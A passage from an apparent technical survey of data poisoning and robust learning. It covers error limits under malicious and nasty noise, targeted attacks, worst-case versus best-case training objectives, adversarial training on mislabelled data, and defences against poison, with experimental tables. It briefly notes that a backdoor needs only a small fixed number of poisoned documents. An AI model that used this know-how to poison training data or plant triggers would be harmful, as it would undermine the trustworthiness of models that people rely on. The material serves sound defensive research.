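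Practical defences are often far from the limit. Koh and colleagues tested three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, so the limit would be 3% if a perfect rule existed, but the error on the spam data rose by 21 percentage points. The comparison is rough because real data seldom have a perfect linear rule, but it suggests that much of the damage came from the particular classifier and filters.

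The same argument helps explain why a backdoor needs so little poison. To hide the correct label of an input that makes up a share τ of the clean data, the attacker has to at least match the number of clean examples of it. Inputs with a secret trigger almost never occur in clean data, so the attacker needs only enough poison for the model to learn the pattern. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a fixed number of documents can plant a backdoor, however large the training set.

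A learner can do better than ε/(1 − ε) if it can randomise its predictions. In the example with two inputs, a learner that predicts the label of v by tossing a coin gets v wrong half the time, so its error is 5.6% whichever rule is true. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) proved that randomised predictions can guarantee an error of half the old limit, ½ × ε/(1 − ε), but no lower. Earlier work had achieved this only with more examples than there are possible inputs. Blanc's algorithm needs far fewer, but it relies on a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest training mistakes.

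Randomness matters mainly because a single input, v, makes up a large share of the data. When no input is that common, the learner can make its random choice separately for each input in advance and keep it, which gives a fixed classifier with about the same error.

### Attacks on a chosen test input

All of these limits concern average error. A targeted attacker knows which input the model will later classify and can use the entire poison budget on that input.

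The damage then depends on how flexible the set of candidate rules is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the candidate rules can produce every combination of labels. For example, straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but they cannot separate any set of four points in every possible way, so straight-line classifiers have VC dimension 3.

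*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can replace a share ε of the training set after seeing the test input. If one of the candidate rules is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error is of order dε, where d is the VC dimension of the set of candidate rules, and a deterministic learner can achieve it.

An example with ten inputs and d = 10 shows where the factor d comes from. Nine of the inputs each make up 2% of the data, and the tenth makes up the remaining 82%. Any combination of labels is possible, so knowing the label of one input doesn't help predict the others. An attacker who can corrupt 1% of the data can mislabel half the examples of any one of the nine inputs, which completely hides that input's true label.

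An untargeted attacker must choose one of the nine inputs, and so affects 2% of future cases. A targeted attacker first sees which input matters and then attacks it. All nine are therefore vulnerable, and together they make up 18% of cases. A learner that has to guess gets half of these wrong, for an overall error of 9%. The same budget causes much more harm because the attacker can use it differently for each target.

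Poisoning does more damage when no candidate rule is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best rule. The simplest case is a learner that predicts the next toss of a coin from past tosses, where the coin lands heads about half the time. Without poison, the best possible error is about 50%. But as the number of heads in the training set rises, a deterministic learner must at some point switch from predicting tails to predicting heads. If the coin's bias puts the data near that point, an attacker who knows the next toss can change a few training examples to make the prediction wrong, which raises the error to nearly 100%.

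A randomised learner can avoid the sudden switch. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed that the lowest error such a learner can achieve is about √(dε) higher than the best rule's, up to logarithmic factors. For a single coin, d is 1 and the extra error is about √ε, or ten percentage points at a poison rate of 1%, ignoring constants.

The square root comes from balancing the effect of an attack against the accuracy lost without one. Suppose the learner gradually raises its probability of predicting heads as the share of heads in the data rises across a range of width w around one half. An attacker who shifts the share by ε changes that probability by about ε/w, so a wider range gives better protection. But within the range the learner sometimes predicts the less likely side, which lowers its accuracy by up to about w even without an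 attack. The two effects are equal when w = √ε, and each is then about √ε. With d equally common coins, the attacker can concentrate on one of them and raise the poison rate there to dε, which gives √(dε).

The learner that achieves this rate picks a rule at random, with higher probability for rules that make fewer training mistakes. A modified version keeps the guarantee even if the attacker sees its random choices before poisoning the data. Collecting more data at the same poison rate does not remove the extra error. For any learner, Chornomaz and colleagues construct a single distribution of clean data on which an attacker can force an excess error of this order at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

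### Attackers who choose which examples to corrupt

The limits also depend on whether the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. In Kearns and Li's model, known as malicious noise, the attacker controls a random subset of the examples. Gao and colleagues use a stronger model, also called nasty noise, in which the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt after seeing all the clean data.

If v makes up 20% of the data, an attacker with a 10% budget can replace half of its examples with copies that have the wrong label, and the two labels are then equally common. A poison rate of ε can therefore hide a disagreement of 2ε, and the rule with the fewest training mistakes has an error of at most about 2ε. Blanc showed that randomised predictions lower this limit to 1.5ε, a smaller improvement than under malicious noise:

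| Poison rate ε | Malicious, fixed rule | Malicious, randomised | Nasty, fixed rule | Nasty, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 30% |

These figures ignore computing time. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed that an efficient defence against malicious noise can also be made to work against nasty noise, for learners that have to succeed on every distribution of clean inputs. If an efficient learner has error τ under malicious noise, another efficient learner has an error of about τ(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise at the same rate. Setting τ = ε/(1 − ε) gives 2ε, as in the table.

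The answer changes when the learner has to succeed on only one known distribution. Blanc and colleagues make the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For any number r, however large, they construct a learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve with malicious noise at some rate ε. No efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy on the same problem with nasty noise at a rate of ε/r.

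The gap is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, meaning that adding the same input once with each label does not change the result. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate ε, an efficient learner exists for nasty noise at any rate below ε/2. The factor of two arises because a malicious attacker needs two false examples to imitate a nasty attacker's replacement of one example. The first repeats the original input with the opposite label, which cancels the original, and the second is the new example. Minimising a symmetric loss without a penalty ignores contradictory pairs because the two losses of each pair always add up to the same constant, which is not true of the hinge and logistic losses.

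A defence proved to work against randomly placed corruption may therefore fail against an attacker who chooses what to delete, especially if the defence relies on knowing the distribution of clean inputs. But that knowledge can also help. Blanc proved that a learner with a trusted sample of unlabelled inputs can reduce the limit under nasty noise from 1.5ε to ε. The sample shows how common each kind of input should be, which makes deletions easier to notice. No known efficient algorithm achieves this for every set of candidate rules, even with a procedure for finding the rule with the fewest training mistakes.

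## Two opposite attitudes to uncertain data

Poisoning happens before training and adversarial examples come after it, and the two situations are dealt with by separate research fields that both call their methods robust. Robust statistics, the source of the Huber loss and least trimmed squares, deals with errors already in the data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for the decision that does best under the least favourable of many plausible distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces this approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Confusingly, Peter Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that deal with outliers.

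### The order of moves

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the contrast as a difference in who moves first. In DRO the learner chooses the parameters w, and an opponent then changes the data on which the model will be used. The learner can't respond, so it prepares for the worst:

minimise over w the **maximum** over Q of the average loss of w on Q

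Here Q ranges over all distributions close to the training data. This is a worst-case objective, also called min-max. In robust statistics the opponent moves first and the learner sees the result. The learner can then treat the training data as a damaged copy of something better, and choose the model and the repair together:

minimise over w the **minimum** over Q of the average loss of w on Q

This is a best-case objective, or min-min.

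Adversarial training is a worst-case objective in which the opponent may shift every input by a small amount δ, of length at most z:

minimise over w the average over i of max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner maximum simulates a later attack. It is usually too hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it by taking one or more steps in the direction that most increases the loss.

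Moving second gives the learner only a limited advantage, because it sees the poisoned data but not which part is poisoned. An attacker who knows the training procedure can also predict how the learner will respond. The defender therefore still chooses the procedure before the attack, and has to judge each procedure by the worst poison it could face, even if the procedure itself minimises a best-case objective.

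### Shifting the inputs under the hinge loss

For a linear classifier, both objectives have a simple form. The margin is t = y(w·x + b), where b is a constant. A shift δ changes it by y(w·δ), which lies between −z‖w‖ and z‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The two extremes occur when the shift points straight towards or straight away from the decision boundary. Writing [a]₊ for the larger of a and 0, the hinge loss becomes

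- [1 − t + z‖w‖]₊ in the worst case
- [1 − t − z‖w‖]₊ in the best case

The table shows both for ‖w‖ = 1 and z = 0.5:

| Margin t | Best case | No shift | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| −3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

A favourable shift removes most of the loss of the example that falls slightly short of margin 1, but only an eighth of the loss of the badly misclassified one. The latter also stays on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so it still influences the model about as much as before. Reducing its loss to zero would take a shift of 4, which would do the same for every other example with a margin of −3 or more.

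The same happens with squared loss on the five-point data, where the clean slope is 1 and the poison is (10,0). If each input can move by up to 0.5, the worst-case loss of an example is (|y − wx| + 0.5|w|)². The best-case loss subtracts 0.5|w| instead and cannot fall below zero. Minimising the totals gives these slopes:

| Objective | Slope |
|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.190 |
| Least squares | 0.231 |
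| Best case | 0.267 |

In this example, adversarial training slightly increases the damage from the poison, and optimistic training with small shifts barely reduces it. Allowing a shift of 10 would let a model with slope 1 fit the poison perfectly, but every slope above 0.286 would then fit all five examples perfectly, so the objective would have the same value for all of those slopes.

Small favourable shifts make more sense when every input is slightly noisy. *Optimistic Robust Optimization with Applications to Machine Learning* (Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov, 2017) shows that an existing classifier by Bi and Zhang minimises the best-case hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. This classifier suits a learner whose training inputs contain measurement errors that later inputs will not. The worst-case version, by Trafalis and Gilbert, suits a learner who expects the errors to continue.

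The two versions also differ in how hard they are to solve. The term z‖w‖ is convex, so adding it keeps the problem convex, and standard solvers find the exact minimum. Subtracting it generally destroys convexity. More generally, the maximum of convex functions is always convex, but their minimum usually is not. For example, the smaller of (w − 1)² and (w + 1)² has two separate minima, at w = −1 and w = 1.

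### Deleting examples as the best case

The favourable change can cancel the effect of a gross outlier only if it can move a few examples any distance while leaving the rest alone. Total-variation distance measures this kind of change. It is the smallest share of one distribution that must move, however far, to produce the other. If an attacker replaces a share ε of the training set, the clean and poisoned sets are at most ε apart.

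Suppose the learner may choose the most favourable distribution within distance ε of the training data. For any given model, the best choice is to take the share ε of examples with the highest losses and turn them into examples with the lowest possible loss. If that loss is zero, the average becomes

(1/n) × the sum of the (1 − ε)n smallest losses

This is the trimmed loss divided by n, so trimming is the best-case objective when an attacker replaces examples. With squared loss, the loss on a replaced example can always be zero, because its label can equal the model's prediction.

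If the learner can only reweight existing examples, the freed weight goes to the example it fits best instead. Rockafellian relaxation reweights examples this way, with a penalty of γ times the total-variation distance between the new weights and equal weights.

In the worst case, the change runs the other way. The opponent takes the share ε with the lowest losses and gives it the highest possible loss. A small example shows the effect on a fitted model. Suppose the learner predicts a single number m, the loss is squared, and ten training records consist of nine zeros and one 10. Labels must lie between 0 and 10, and ε is 10%, or one record. The best case replaces the record with the highest loss by one with label m. The worst case, for the predictions below, replaces a zero by a second 10. The average losses are:

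| Prediction m | Best case | Training data | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.9 | **9** | 17 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 10 | **16** |

The best-case objective gives 0, ordinary training gives 1 and the worst-case objective gives 2. The right answer is 0 if the 10 is a forgery and every honest record is zero, but 2 if the 10 is genuine and such cases may become twice as common after training. The learner can't tell from the ten records which is true, so it has to decide whether forged training data or a change in the data after training is the likelier danger.

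Worst-case objectives that only reweight the data are also sensitive to poison. A common one minimises the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst share α of examples. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) works through a case in which a share ε of the data, smaller than α, has loss z and the rest has loss 0. The poison fills part of the worst tail, so the objective is εz/α. With 1% poison at a loss of 100, the ordinary average loss is 1, the average over the worst 5% is 20, and a trimmed loss that drops the worst 5% is 0.

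Experiments show the same weakness. A 2021 study by Zhai and colleagues, cited in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), found that standard DRO became unstable and performed poorly when the data contained outliers.

### How the charge for a repair shapes the loss

Instead of limiting how much of the data may change, a best-case objective can charge for each change. The form of the charge then determines which robust loss results. Suppose the learner may correct the label of an example by any amount u, at a price of 2δ for each unit, where δ is now a fixed threshold. For a residual r, the cost is

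minimum over u of (r − u)² + 2δ|u|

If |r| is at most δ, it is best to leave the label unchanged, and the loss is r². Otherwise, the best correction leaves a residual of size δ, and the loss is δ² + 2δ(|r| − δ) = 2δ|r| − δ². Together, these two cases give the Huber loss. Okuno (2024), in *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression*, attributes the result for linear models to Gannaz and extends it to any regression function.

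If the penalty for any correction is instead c², regardless of its size, the loss is the smaller of r² and c². This is the truncated squared loss, which recovers the clean line on the five-point data, where the Huber loss fails.

Jiang and Xie developed the best-case approach in *Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (2021) for decision problems in which some scenarios have an extremely high or infinite cost. A worst-case objective would concentrate on these scenarios. They show that best-case problems are NP-hard in general, although a solver can often treat them as convex problems with some integer variables. In *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (2024), they identify the loss of convexity as the main difficulty.

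One of their examples, which Blanchet and colleagues describe, recovers the median. The learner estimates a single number m from n records by minimising Σ ωᵢrᵢ², where rᵢ is the distance of record i from m. The learner also chooses the positive weights ωᵢ, under the condition that their reciprocals 1/ωᵢ add up to n². The most favourable weights are inversely proportional to the distances. Substituting them gives

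(Σ |rᵢ|)²/n²

This objective is smallest at the median, which is 0 for the nine zeros and one 10. In a regression, the same weights would give the least absolute errors method, which has a breakdown point of zero, so an optimistic objective is not automatically robust to poisoned data.

### Weight penalties as worst-case protection

Many learning algorithms implicitly use a worst-case objective. The standard SVM minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor prove in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) that such a penalty is equivalent to protection against the worst shift of the inputs.

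Their opponent has a total budget c for the whole training set and can divide it among the examples in any way. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, the worst total hinge loss is

Σ [1 − tᵢ]₊ + c‖w‖

The proof starts from the fact that shifting an input by a distance s raises its hinge loss by at most s‖w‖. Shifts with a total budget of c therefore add at most c‖w‖. The opponent can reach this limit by spending the whole budget on one misclassified example, whose loss is already positive, so every bit of the shift raises it. Such an example always exists, because no classifier classifies every example correctly.

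For the two margins in the earlier table, the losses without any shift are 0.6 and 4.0, a total of 4.6. With ‖w‖ = 1, the worst total is 5.1 if the examples share a budget of 0.5, and 5.6 if each has its own budget of 0.5, as in adversarial training. With 1,000 examples, separate budgets of 0.5 would allow a total shift of 500, and the extra loss could reach 500‖w‖. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets far too cautious when the disturbances are noise, since noise rarely moves every example in its worst direction at once.

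The penalty depends on how the size of the opponent's shifts is measured. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the shift, the penalty is on the length of w. If it applies to the largest change in any single input feature, the penalty is on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The usual SVM penalizes the squared length, which gives the same classifiers if the penalty constant is adjusted to match. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, the formula is only an upper limit on the worst-case loss.

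Because of this equivalence, using both kinds of protection can be redundant. Norton and colleagues point out that if an SVM already has a squared penalty, adding an equal worst-case shift for every example gives the same solution as using a different value of its constant without the shift.

In regression, the effect of assuming the worst depends on what the opponent can change. Suppose the opponent can change the labels, and the vector of changes has Euclidean norm at most τ. If the vector of residuals has norm R, the worst total squared loss is (R + τ)². The same parameters minimise R and (R + τ)², so training for the worst labels gives ordinary least squares again. Okuno found no evidence that assuming the worst about the labels helps.

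Assuming the worst about inputs changes the fit because it penalises predictions that react strongly to small input changes. In Okuno's approximation for small shifts, this penalty has more weight at examples with large residuals. A poisoned example that the model fits badly can therefore have even more influence than it would without the penalty.

A weight penalty protects a model against small further changes to its data, but it does not identify examples that are already wrong. This fits Long and Servedio's finding that adding a standard penalty does not remove their limit on convex losses.

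### No guarantee from optimism alone

Even when the data are poisoned, the worst-case objective has the advantage of limiting the model's average loss on clean data, provided the clean distribution lies within distance ε of the training data. The clean distribution is then one of the distributions over which the learner takes the maximum, so the model's average loss on it can't exceed the worst-case value. In the example with ten records, the prediction 2 guarantees an average loss of at most 16.

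The best-case value is only a lower limit on the average loss on clean data. For the prediction 0, that loss could be as low as 0, but it could also be as high as 20. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object to the best-case formulation for this reason and call it "antithetical to a robust formulation". They argue that its supporters justify it indirectly, by showing that it reproduces methods already known to work.

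The bound that Jagielski and colleagues proved for the trimmed loss is some direct evidence in its favour, although the bound doesn't cover some of the clean examples.

The worst-case guarantee is often useless. Chan and colleagues show that for any ε above zero, a plausible distribution can put a share ε of its mass on any single point. If the loss is unbounded, the worst-case value is therefore infinite for every model. The limit on labels in the ten-record example prevented this. Even when the loss is bounded, the worst-case objective puts extra weight on the examples with the highest losses, which are often the ones a defender would want to remove.

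### Structure in the clean data

Chan and colleagues trace both problems to the lack of any assumption about the clean data. If clean data could have any distribution, a strange record might always be genuine, and there would be no justification for removing it. A learner can recognise outliers only if it assumes that clean data would rarely contain them.

They solve this by keeping the worst case but considering only distributions with the assumed structure. Suppose that clean measurements follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre, and that an attacker can replace at most 10% of them. The learner has unlimited data, in which 10% of the records equal 10 and the rest follow a bell curve centred on 0.

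Without the assumption, the clean data might contain twice as many records at 10. With it, clean records should almost never equal exactly 10, so all the records at 10 must be poison. They use up the attacker's whole budget, so the other 90% are untouched. Only a centre of 0 is consistent with these untouched records, because any other centre would imply too few records in one of the tails. The true centre is then the only remaining possibility, so it is also the worst case.

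Structure does not expose every attack. Two bell curves whose centres are half a standard deviation apart differ in only about 20% of their mass. An attacker who changes 10% of the data can turn either curve into the same mixture, halfway between them. The learner's best choice is then the midpoint, which is wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation. This poison lies among the honest records, as clean-label poison does.

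Chan and colleagues compared their approach with Huber's classic estimator for data with a known, single-peaked shape and an unknown centre. Both methods give a range that should contain the true centre, and at the same reliability, the range from Chan and colleagues' method is never wider than Huber's. They conclude that worst-case methods are overcautious because learners usually apply them without structure, not because of the worst-case approach itself.

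Structure can also give the best-case objective a guarantee. Blanchet and colleagues state a theorem, based on work by Zhu and colleagues, about estimating the mean of data whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The learner considers only resilient distributions, meaning those whose mean barely moves when someone deletes a small share of the data. It then chooses the most favourable resilient distribution close to the training data and uses its mean. With high probability the error is at most a constant times

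σ × (ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n))

where σ measures the spread, d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. (The formula leaves out a small term for the chance of failure.) No method can improve on how this error depends on ε, d and n. At 1% poison the first part is about 0.02σ, compared with 0.1σ for the √ε rate that applies when only the variance is limited, ignoring constants in both cases. The theorem concerns the exact minimum, and finding it may be hard.

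Resilience makes the guarantee possible. The chosen distribution and the clean one are both close to the training data, so they share most of their mass. Because both are resilient, deleting the part they do not share barely moves either mean, so both means lie near the mean of the shared part. This reasoning applies to any resilient distribution near the training data, so the guarantee depends mostly on restricting the choice to resilient distributions and less on choosing the most favourable one.

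The assumed structure can also be wrong. Okuno tested this with linear regressions on three inputs, comparing the Huber loss with a worst-case loss for shifted inputs. When the true relationship was linear and 5% of the labels were too high by 10, a little optimism greatly reduced how much the fitted models varied from one training set to the next. Okuno then generated data without outliers from exponential, cosine and quadratic functions, but still fitted linear models. Here, greater optimism could increase both this variation and the average error of the fitted models. Greater pessimism almost always reduced the variation, though its effect on the average error depended on the function. When the model has the wrong shape, clean examples that follow the true curve can have large residuals, and an optimistic learner gives less weight to the examples that would reveal the mistake.

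## Adversarial training and certificates applied to poisoned data

A model can be trained on poisoned data and then attacked with adversarial examples, so a defender may want protection from both. Adversarial training helps against adversarial examples but makes wrong labels harder to deal with.

In a simple example, three training inputs lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. All are truly positive, but the one at 1 is mislabelled as negative. A flexible classifier can fit all the labels by predicting negative only in a tiny interval around 1. To fit them all under adversarial training with shifts of up to 0.6, it would have to predict negative from 0.4 to 1.6, and positive from −0.6 to 0.6 and from 1.4 to 2.6. The negative range overlaps both positive ranges, so at least one example must keep a high worst-case loss.

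Adversarial training has the benefit that the network can't simply memorise a false label. But a memorised example has almost no gradient, whereas an example the network cannot fit keeps affecting the parameters until training ends. Adversarial training has no way to ignore such an example, and some variants increase its influence by giving extra weight to examples that are hard to classify robustly.

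### Why fitting wrong labels creates adversarial examples

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that a classifier that fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, cannot be robust to adversarial examples.

Suppose that most of the data lie in small balls of radius ρ, and that all the inputs in a ball truly belong to the same class. If the training set is large enough, every ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled training example. A classifier that fits this example misclassifies it. Any other input in the ball is at most 2ρ away, so an attacker who can shift inputs by 2ρ can create an adversarial example by moving that input to the mislabelled point. The error under attack is therefore at least the share of the data that lies in the balls.

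The theorem requires (K/η) × log(K/δ) training examples, where K is the number of equally likely balls that together contain all the data, η is the probability that a label is flipped, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 92,000 examples.

Ordinary accuracy may not reveal the problem. A classifier could be right on every input except the mislabelled training examples themselves. Its error on new inputs would be practically zero, but an attacker could fool it on every one of those inputs.

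A model's robustness therefore depends partly on what it can fit. In one of Sanyal and colleagues' constructions, the inputs are numbers close to an integer, and the label depends on certain binary digits of that integer. A classifier that uses only the nearest integer must give the same label to every input around it. It cannot fit a few flipped labels there, so it does best by predicting the majority label, which makes it both accurate and robust. A classifier made of arbitrary intervals can fit every label and still be perfectly accurate on new inputs, but an attacker can then fool it on at least 10% of them.

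Sanyal and colleagues also inspected the training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong. Some were already mislabelled in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 data, and others were correctly labelled but unusual. Adversarial training could not distinguish a rare kind of dog from a cat labelled as a dog, and fitted neither. This partly explains why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Trimming has the same difficulty with rare patients. Memorising wrong labels is only one cause of adversarial examples, since networks are far more vulnerable than it alone would make them.

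The original theorem requires balls that each contain a single class, and it is unclear whether real data have them. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) removed this condition in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. They showed that the error under attack is at least a quarter of the share of data in a chosen region if the training set is large compared with the number of small balls needed to cover that region.

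For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the theorem would require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples to explain an effect that experiments show with 50,000. A better proof can't close this gap without further assumptions, because Paleka and Sanyal show that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, some classifier can fit about 1.01^d noisy examples and still resist almost all attacks. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 19 trillion examples. Training evidently doesn't produce such classifiers in practice, so the explanation must lie partly in how networks learn or in the structure of real data. The theorem is much more useful when the data contain dense clusters. If 20% of the data lie in a cube no wider than the allowed shift, on the order of 1/η examples are enough to guarantee an error of at least 5% under attack.

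Paleka and Sanyal prove that random label flips guarantee almost as much adversarial error as the most harmful flips an attacker could choose at the same rate, if the data set and the allowed shift are slightly larger. In the preference data, by contrast, targeted flips did far more damage than random ones. Human labelling mistakes were less harmful than random flips in Paleka and Sanyal's experiments.

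Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear regression with more parameters than examples. They prove that the smallest weights that fit noisy data exactly can predict well on ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable to small shifts in those inputs. A ridge penalty prevents the exact fit, but under suitable conditions no strength of penalty makes the error small on both ordinary and shifted inputs.

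### Outlier-robust adversarial training

If a robust model must leave some labels unfitted, the training objective can allow for it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, combine adversarial training with a trimmed loss in a method called ORAT. For each of the n training examples, ORAT finds the worst small change to the input. It then ranks the resulting losses from the largest, L₁, to the smallest, Lₙ, and minimises

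(1/(k − m)) × (Lₘ₊₁ + Lₘ₊₂ + … + Lₖ)

Training discards the m largest losses because they probably belong to outliers. It also discards the n − k smallest, so that easy examples from the majority do not outweigh rarer ones. With n = 1,000 examples, m = 100 and k = 900, training uses the losses ranked 101st to 900th. Setting m = 0 and k = n gives ordinary adversarial training.

Ranking the whole data set at every step would be slow, so Hu and colleagues replace it with two adjustable thresholds, a and b. Each example then contributes

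min(b, max(L − a, 0))

where L is its worst-case loss. This is flat below a, rises until L reaches a + b, and is flat again above that. It is therefore a bounded loss whose cap adjusts to the data. Training proceeds in small batches:

1. Approximate the worst change to each input, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Update the network using only the examples whose losses lie between a and a + b.
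3. Adjust a and b towards values that exclude the intended number of examples at each end.

The extra cost over adversarial training is small, since finding the worst changes takes most of the time in both.

Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that nearly minimises the ORAT loss also nearly minimises the error rate under attack. One condition is that some classifier makes no errors even on altered inputs, which rules out random wrong labels in the distribution. Their bound on performance on new data assumes that all training examples come from the same distribution. They leave the case of clean data mixed with outliers to future work, so their theory does not show that ORAT withstands poisoning.

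The evidence for that is experimental and concerns random label errors. Hu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels wrong, then tested them on images whose pixels an attacker could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels:

| Training method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.4% |
| Adversarial training | 20.3% |
| GAIRAT (weights examples by difficulty) | 19.8% |
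| MAIL (weights examples by difficulty) | 16.6% |
| Trimming first, then adversarial training | 19.6% |
| ORAT | 22.3% |

GAIRAT and MAIL did worse than plain adversarial training, which fits the concern about giving hard examples more weight. Removing high-loss examples once, before adversarial training, did not help either. ORAT, by contrast, can change which examples it treats as outliers as the network improves.

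But the gain is modest. Without wrong labels, adversarial training reached 48.2% and ORAT 50.1%, so ORAT recovered only about two of the 28 points lost to wrong labels. Against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, ORAT led adversarial training by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points across three data sets. ORAT's small advantage on the original labels may come from mistakes already in those data sets.

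### Worst-case training on a contaminated sample

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* gives a guarantee against both threats, though only for linear models. The attacker replaces a share ε of the clean sample with arbitrary data, and the distribution of inputs may shift after training. The learner minimises the worst-case average loss over all distributions within distance ρ of the clean one, where distance is the average amount the inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other.

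The learner has no access to the clean distribution, so some earlier formulations centred the range of distributions on the contaminated data and widened it to allow for outliers. As the allowed shift ρ goes to zero, one of these minimises the average loss over the fraction 1 − ε of examples with the highest losses. This is the reverse of trimming, because it ignores the examples that the model fits best and keeps the outliers.

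The 2025 method treats the two threats separately. For the hinge and logistic losses, the worst shift adds exactly ρ‖w‖ to the average clean loss. Xu and colleagues proved a similar equivalence between weight penalties and input shifts. The result does not hold for the squared loss, because moving a tiny share of the data very far would make its average infinite. The remaining problem is to minimise the average clean loss plus this penalty when some of the data are false.

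The algorithm uses another way of writing the loss. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − t) is the largest value of a(1 − t) for a multiplier a between 0 and 1. With t = y(w·x), the data affect the update of w only through the average of the vectors aᵢyᵢxᵢ. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute aᵢyᵢxᵢ for every example from the recent multipliers.
2. Estimate the average of these vectors with a method that resists outliers.
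3. Move w in the direction of this average, allowing for the penalty.
4. Update all the multipliers using the new w.

The last step uses the poisoned examples without protection. This is safe because each multiplier stays within fixed limits and affects only its own example's vector, and the robust average is already designed to handle that vector being false. The final model is a weighted average of the values of w from all rounds.

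If the clean inputs have variance at most σ² in every direction, the worst-case loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times

σ × √ε × ‖w*‖

where w* is the best solution. (For losses steeper than the hinge loss, the bound grows in proportion to the steepness.) The guarantee needs about (d log d)/ε examples for d inputs, or roughly 46,000 for 100 inputs and 1% poison, ignoring constants. It makes no assumption about the labels.

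The length of w* matters because a boundary close to many examples requires large weights. Under the hinge loss, w = 0 has an average loss of 1, so the penalty ρ‖w*‖ cannot exceed 1, and ‖w*‖ is at most 1/ρ. Training for a larger shift therefore also improves the guarantee against poison, but it makes the model more conservative.

### Adversarial training as a defence against poison

Adversarial training can also protect against poison directly if the attacker can only alter inputs slightly. If the attacker shifts training inputs by at most z and leaves their labels correct, each original input is within z of its poisoned version, so adversarial training with radius z covers it. A model's average loss on the original inputs therefore cannot exceed its average worst-case loss within z of the poisoned ones.

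This holds even if the attacker alters the entire training set, leaving no clean examples for trimming to keep. It does not help against wrong labels or large changes. Tao and colleagues proposed adversarial training against availability attacks in 2021, according to *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021). But low average loss is not enough against a targeted attack, because the attacker needs to change only one prediction.

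Geiping and colleagues therefore exposed the network to targeted poison during training. Their defence uses gradient matching, an attack that alters training images slightly so that their gradients push a network towards misclassifying a chosen target. For every small batch, the defence takes these steps:

1. Split the batch at random, with about three quarters of the images as poison and the rest as stand-ins for the unknown target.
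2. Choose the most common label among the poison images as the false label for the targets.
3. Alter the poison images in five steps of gradient matching, so that training on them would push the targets towards the false label.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

A real attacker uses about 250 steps because they have to prepare the poison on a substitute network. The defender needs fewer steps because they can use the current state of the network being trained.

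They tested the defence on image classifiers, with 20 trials per attack. Where possible, the attacker knew about the defence and trained the substitute network with it:

| Attack | Part retrained on poison | Success, no defence | Success, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, already trained | 80% | 0% |
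| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% |

With only 20 trials, no successes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

The defence works much like outlier tolerance. An undefended network moves the target into the class of the poisoned images. The defended network instead puts poisoned images that resemble the target into the target's class, treating them as mislabelled rather than fitting their given labels.

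The next table compares defences against Bullseye Polytope when only the last layer is retrained and 1% of the data is poisoned. The filters received the exact number of poisoned images. Differentially private training limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 min |
| Activation clustering (filter) | 0% | 91.3% | 7 min |
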